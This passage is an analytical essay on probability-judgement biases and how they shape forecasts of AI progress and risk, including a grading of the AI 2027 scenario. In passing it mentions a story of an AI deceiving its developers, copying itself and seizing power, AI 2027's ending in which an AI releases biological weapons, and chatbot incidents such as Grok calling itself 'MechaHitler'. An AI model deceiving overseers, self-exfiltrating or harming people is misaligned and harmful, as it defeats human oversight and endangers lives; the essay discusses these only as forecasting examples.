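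The mistake is clearer when people see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". When others were told only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost all correctly ranked "bank teller" higher.

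People still made the mistake when money was at stake. Students chose a sequence of colours and won money if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. More than 60% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the first sequence is the second with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence has more green, so it looks more like what the die should produce. When Tversky and Kahneman spelled out the argument for the shorter sequence, 76% of another group accepted it, far more than accepted a similar argument about Linda.

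The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the dispute. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking about frequencies sometimes reduced the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that asking about frequencies did not reliably remove the error. The error is real, but its size depends a lot on the wording. A forecaster can use the same method by imagining 100 possible futures and counting how many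 fit each description. This makes it easy to see that the futures in which governments sign a treaty and humanity survives are among the futures in which humanity survives.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. They cite Maya Bar-Hillel, who offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, putting the marble back each time. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red has a 48% chance. Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a 52% chance. People preferred the first bet to one with a 50% chance, and preferred the 50% bet to the second.

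This error makes a careful plan to make AI safe look too likely to succeed. A story in which an AI deceives its developers, copies itself and then seizes power also describes a plan with many steps, so readers may overrate its likelihood too.

### Listing the possibilities

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

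P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When a possibility is split into a list of more specific ones, people judge it at least as likely as before, because the list reminds them of things they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had various causes. On average, the students gave natural causes 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, they gave 32% for the whole category and a total of 53% for its parts.

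Suppose the support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and the support for avoiding one is 4, so a listener gives catastrophe a 20% chance. If a pessimist doubles the support for catastrophe by describing several routes to it, the listener's estimate rises to 33%. If an optimist instead doubles the support for avoiding catastrophe by describing several ways to escape it, the estimate falls to 11%. Neither speaker has to tell the listener anything new about how likely each route is.

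In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues qualified the theory by showing that listing untypical examples of an event can lower people's estimates of its probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. The listed diseases seem to have drawn attention away from more typical causes such as heart disease and cancer. Someone who argues for an outcome by listing far-fetched ways it could happen may therefore make it seem less likely.

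People also tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Students who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including the ignition system. Those causes now belonged in "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

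This is the best psychological evidence for the woman's position in the opening conversation. Forecasters who work from a list of scenarios probably do underestimate the chance that something not on the list will happen. But she still has to say how much of that chance belongs to her outcome.

In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen attributed such results to partition dependence. In their account, people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose a woman believes, on reflection, that an outcome has a 5% chance, but she moves only 80% of the way there from her starting point. If the list has two items, she starts at 50% and ends at 14%. If it has ten, she starts at 10% and ends at 6%. This is the same formula as for model uncertainty, with a fallback that comes from the principle of indifference, though no one chose it. Fox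 and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew more about a subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

Some people don't adjust at all. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean that they have no idea. A survey that treats these answers as probabilities can badly overstate the chance of an unlikely event. If 70% of respondents think an event has a 1% chance and the other 30% say 50% because they don't know, the average is 15.7%, even though perhaps nobody surveyed has any reason to expect the event.

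In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios, such as ways Canada might break up. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave the possible futures tended to add up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the open-minded, flexible thinkers he calls "foxes", who otherwise forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea. The foxes could see how each scenario might come true, and kept assigning probability to more of them.

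The forecaster Hickman describes making this mistake herself in *How Not To Predict The Future*. In September 2022, the forecasting site INFER was asking whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She considered that he might die, retire, fall to a coup or take a different title, and gave each a small probability. She ended up with a 72% chance that he would stay, when the crowd's figure was 94%. He stayed. Hickman says she had overlooked how easy it is to add items to such a list and how hard it is to judge very small chances.

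Hickman also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. She got 16.1% by assigning her own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, and 1.7% using a colleague's model based on whether AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity. She advises forecasters to try several models, average the results and then consult their intuition. Averaging may limit the effect of one bad model, but the result still depends on which models people have proposed.

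One reason Carlsmith later gave for raising his estimate also concerns how he had divided the question. He had put the overall risk at 5% and the chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system by 2070 at 65%. Hickman quotes him explaining that these figures implied about a 92% chance of being fine once such systems existed. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he didn't expect to feel that safe. Multiplying his premises had led to a figure he rejected when he considered it directly, though his direct reaction could have been wrong.

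| How someone reaches an estimate | Usual effect on the favoured outcome |
|---|---|
| Imagines one convincing story that leads to it | Raises its probability |
| Lists typical ways it could happen | Raises it |
| Lists typical ways it could fail to happen | Lowers it |
| Treats it as one of two possibilities | Pulls it towards 50% |
| Treats it as one of twenty possibilities | Pulls it towards 5% |
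| Leaves it under "anything else" at the end of a list | Lowers it |

The multiple-stage fallacy is one of the errors that make probability estimates lower. The experiments give no reason to think that people in general overrate or underrate unlikely outcomes, so a critic has to know how someone made a forecast before correcting it.

### "Nothing ever happens"

Some people skip the scenarios and rely on the internet slogan "nothing ever happens". Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, grants that it is a reasonable default for most questions on most days, since most predicted catastrophes don't happen. Some evidence supports this default. According to Zucker, Tetlock collected 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, and the predictions were less accurate than those of simple statistical models that extended recent trends.

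INFER's forecasters should have remembered the rule when they were asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections in 2023. In February, after the ruling junta published new election rules and announced plans to test voting machines, the crowd's forecast climbed from 35% to 58% in under a month. By December it had fallen to roughly 0%.

The share of forecasting questions that resolve "no" mostly reflects how people write the questions, rather than how often unusual things happen. An unchanged situation counted as "no" when the question was about Myanmar but as "yes" when it was about Xi Jinping. If a site asks separately about ten candidates for one job, nine of the questions resolve "no", even if the tenth candidate's appointment is a great surprise. A better test is whether events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Zucker says that prices on the betting sites Polymarket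 and Kalshi are well calibrated across tens of thousands of questions, which suggests that people who price unusual events carefully can forecast better than people who rely on a slogan.

The rule can also look better than it is. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. In most years the second scores slightly better. Though wrong about the risk, the second forecaster has a 55% chance of going 30 years, a whole career, without a miss. Covid ended some records like this, and Zucker blames the rule for experts being slow to take the virus seriously.

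Small chances also add up, over time and across events. A 2% yearly risk becomes a 40% risk over 25 years. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. So the man in the opening conversation can't reasonably say that nothing strange will happen, but the woman can't apply the 63% to her own event, which still has a 1% chance.

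It is also unclear what "nothing" means when the world is already changing quickly. "No change" and "the trend continues" usually give the same forecast for a country's borders, but not for AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was doubling the speed of programmers at leading companies, and his guess that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months. They assumed that at 20 times normal speed a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up its AI. The gain is 1 at twice normal speed and 19 at 20 times normal speed, so it has to double a little over four times, which would take until May 2028 if the trend continued. A sceptic who says the trend will stop is also predicting an event, though a familiar kind, since most trends stop.

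The evidence from long-range forecasts is thin. Sempere quotes Tetlock as saying in 2015 that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. A later study by Tetlock and others found that experts predicting slow-moving political changes over 25 years had a Brier score of 0.07. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 0 for a perfect forecast. If such changes happen 8% of the time, somebody who answers 8% to every question also scores about 0.07, so a low score may show little more than that the forecaster knew the changes were rare.

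Zucker reports what 269 forecasters on the site Metaculus expect of AI by 2050. They gave a 10% chance that progress fizzles out and a 12% chance that AI causes human extinction. The remaining 78% went to three futures in which AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, including 30% for a dystopia. Someone who believed the slogan would object to nearly all of these forecasts. But few of the forecasters can have tested their judgement on anything similar, and Zucker notes that those who predicted extinction can't be rewarded if they are right.

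### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have made errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on shorter-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from spring 2026 for when artificial general intelligence would exist, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. To qualify, a system had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

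In 2025 many forecasters made the opposite mistake. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), participants in one survey expected AI to solve 88% of the problems on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best system solved 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

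Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their minds. It adds that some people expect human-level AI to come late because they think test scores will rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise fast but don't think the tests measure what matters. Only the first group has to revise its date when scores beat its forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute's finding gives some of its experts more reason to revise their dates than others.

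A complicated forecast can also go wrong because of one number. The 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which Yudkowsky criticised in his dialogue with Humbali, had many inputs. According to a later assessment by Alexander, quoted by a reader in the forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.7 at the first rate and 243 at the second. Alexander says the smaller errors also all made powerful AI look further off. People who distrusted the report because it had so many parts were right to distrust it, but they could not tell from its complexity whether its date was too early or too late.

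### AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes, period by period, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, people slow down in time. In the other, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and humanity dies out. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

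In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones. He and his co-authors accepted that trade-off because a detailed scenario gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely. One co-author, Kokotajlo, had written a forecast in 2021 of the next five years of AI, and its outline turned out remarkably accurate, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. However, it predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that largely failed to appear. The forecast's success is evidence of skill, though people only went back to it because it had done well.

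The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier objection that there is "some very small probability" of the future going exactly as the story describes. The same is true of any detailed story, even one that turns out to be correct. Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is about 1%, but the chance that at least 13 are right is 97%. A better test of whether to take a scenario seriously is how many of its claims come true, and whether the failures change where it is heading.

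In February 2026 Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project graded the story's claims about 2025. For each measurable claim, they compared actual progress with predicted progress. Overall, the pace of progress was about 65% of what was predicted.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
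| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and this gave their own scenario a lower score. One of the most important trends, the length of programming task that AI can usually complete, was at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure comes from a curve the team had originally published with a mistake. The prediction about the speed-up of AI research scored very badly, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the story, as one of them explained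 in a reply at Second Thoughts.

The graders judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on pace. AI agents arrived and impressed people in demonstrations, but they bungled ordinary tasks and didn't attract many users. Programmers, however, took to them quickly. The graders admit that some of these predictions were easy, and that one passage was already true when they published it. Other predictions were vague. In the story, companies would update their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean retraining every day or week. That reader would have given a lower mark.

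A correct prediction is evidence for a scenario only to the extent that the outcome was less likely under rival views. If the scenario implied a 90% chance of unreliable agents in 2025 and sceptics put it at 80%, seeing such agents multiplies the odds in the scenario's favour by only 1.125. The revenue figure is better evidence, because many other forecasters guessed too low.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available AI models would fade in importance.

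### What later evidence did to the dates

If the world follows a scenario at 65% of its pace, the events come in the same order but later. The story's transition from automated programming to superintelligence takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. So a scenario can have nearly every date wrong and still be right about the direction, provided its mistakes have a common cause, such as overestimating the speed of progress. Adjusting the pace would not have corrected the scenario if progress had stopped or if AI had turned out to be no help with research.

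Around the time of the grading, many people took the slower pace as a sign that the scenario had failed. Marcus had already declared it postponed in November 2025. In January, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article, quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert. He said that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that the world's enormous inertia would delay a complete transformation of society. Murray was arguing from complexity, but he gave a mechanism, inertia, which is a reason to expect delay in particular.

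The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027, and he and his colleagues thought events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. They still disagreed widely. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that full automation would come after October 2070.

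Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also noted in August that three methods, based on the length of tasks, the speed-up of programming and company revenue, gave similar dates. They took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were sound. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, this part of the story is five months ahead of schedule.

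The methods had agreed partly because they shared assumptions, so their agreement was weak evidence that the assumptions were true. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to doubt their model in August, but they could not have known from that doubt alone that its forecast was too slow, especially after a year in which events had moved more slowly than in their scenario.

They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Others are less convinced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to the METR report. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can handle in messy everyday work are far shorter than either the tests or the story imply, and that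 the gap is growing. Murray's prediction of delay therefore still has some support. The METR estimate and Naam's data could both be accurate, because the estimate covers one company's overall pace and the data cover single tasks at two others.

### Why the record says little about extinction

The two endings of *AI 2027* begin from roughly the same premises, and the graders have so far checked only the part they share. Even a perfect score would therefore not make one ending more likely relative to the other, though it could change the overall risk. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI reaches the point where the endings divide, and a 25% chance of extinction if it does, the overall risk is 10%. If the evidence about pace persuades her to raise the 40% to 80%, the risk doubles to 20%. But figures for revenue and programming speed are not evidence about the 25%, which is where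 she disagrees with most optimists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the same limitation. Experts who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have overestimated or underestimated its dangers, but their errors about test scores don't show which.

Forecasters can't fix this by waiting for the answer. Sempere points out that questions about human extinction resolve too late for anybody to learn from them. If a high forecast persuades people to take precautions and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the precautions worked or the forecast was wrong. A reader of the grading similarly complained that no one can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong.

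Some smaller claims about AI's behaviour can be graded. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless users deliberately provoked them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The graders list this as a possible counterexample but couldn't decide how much it should count, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.
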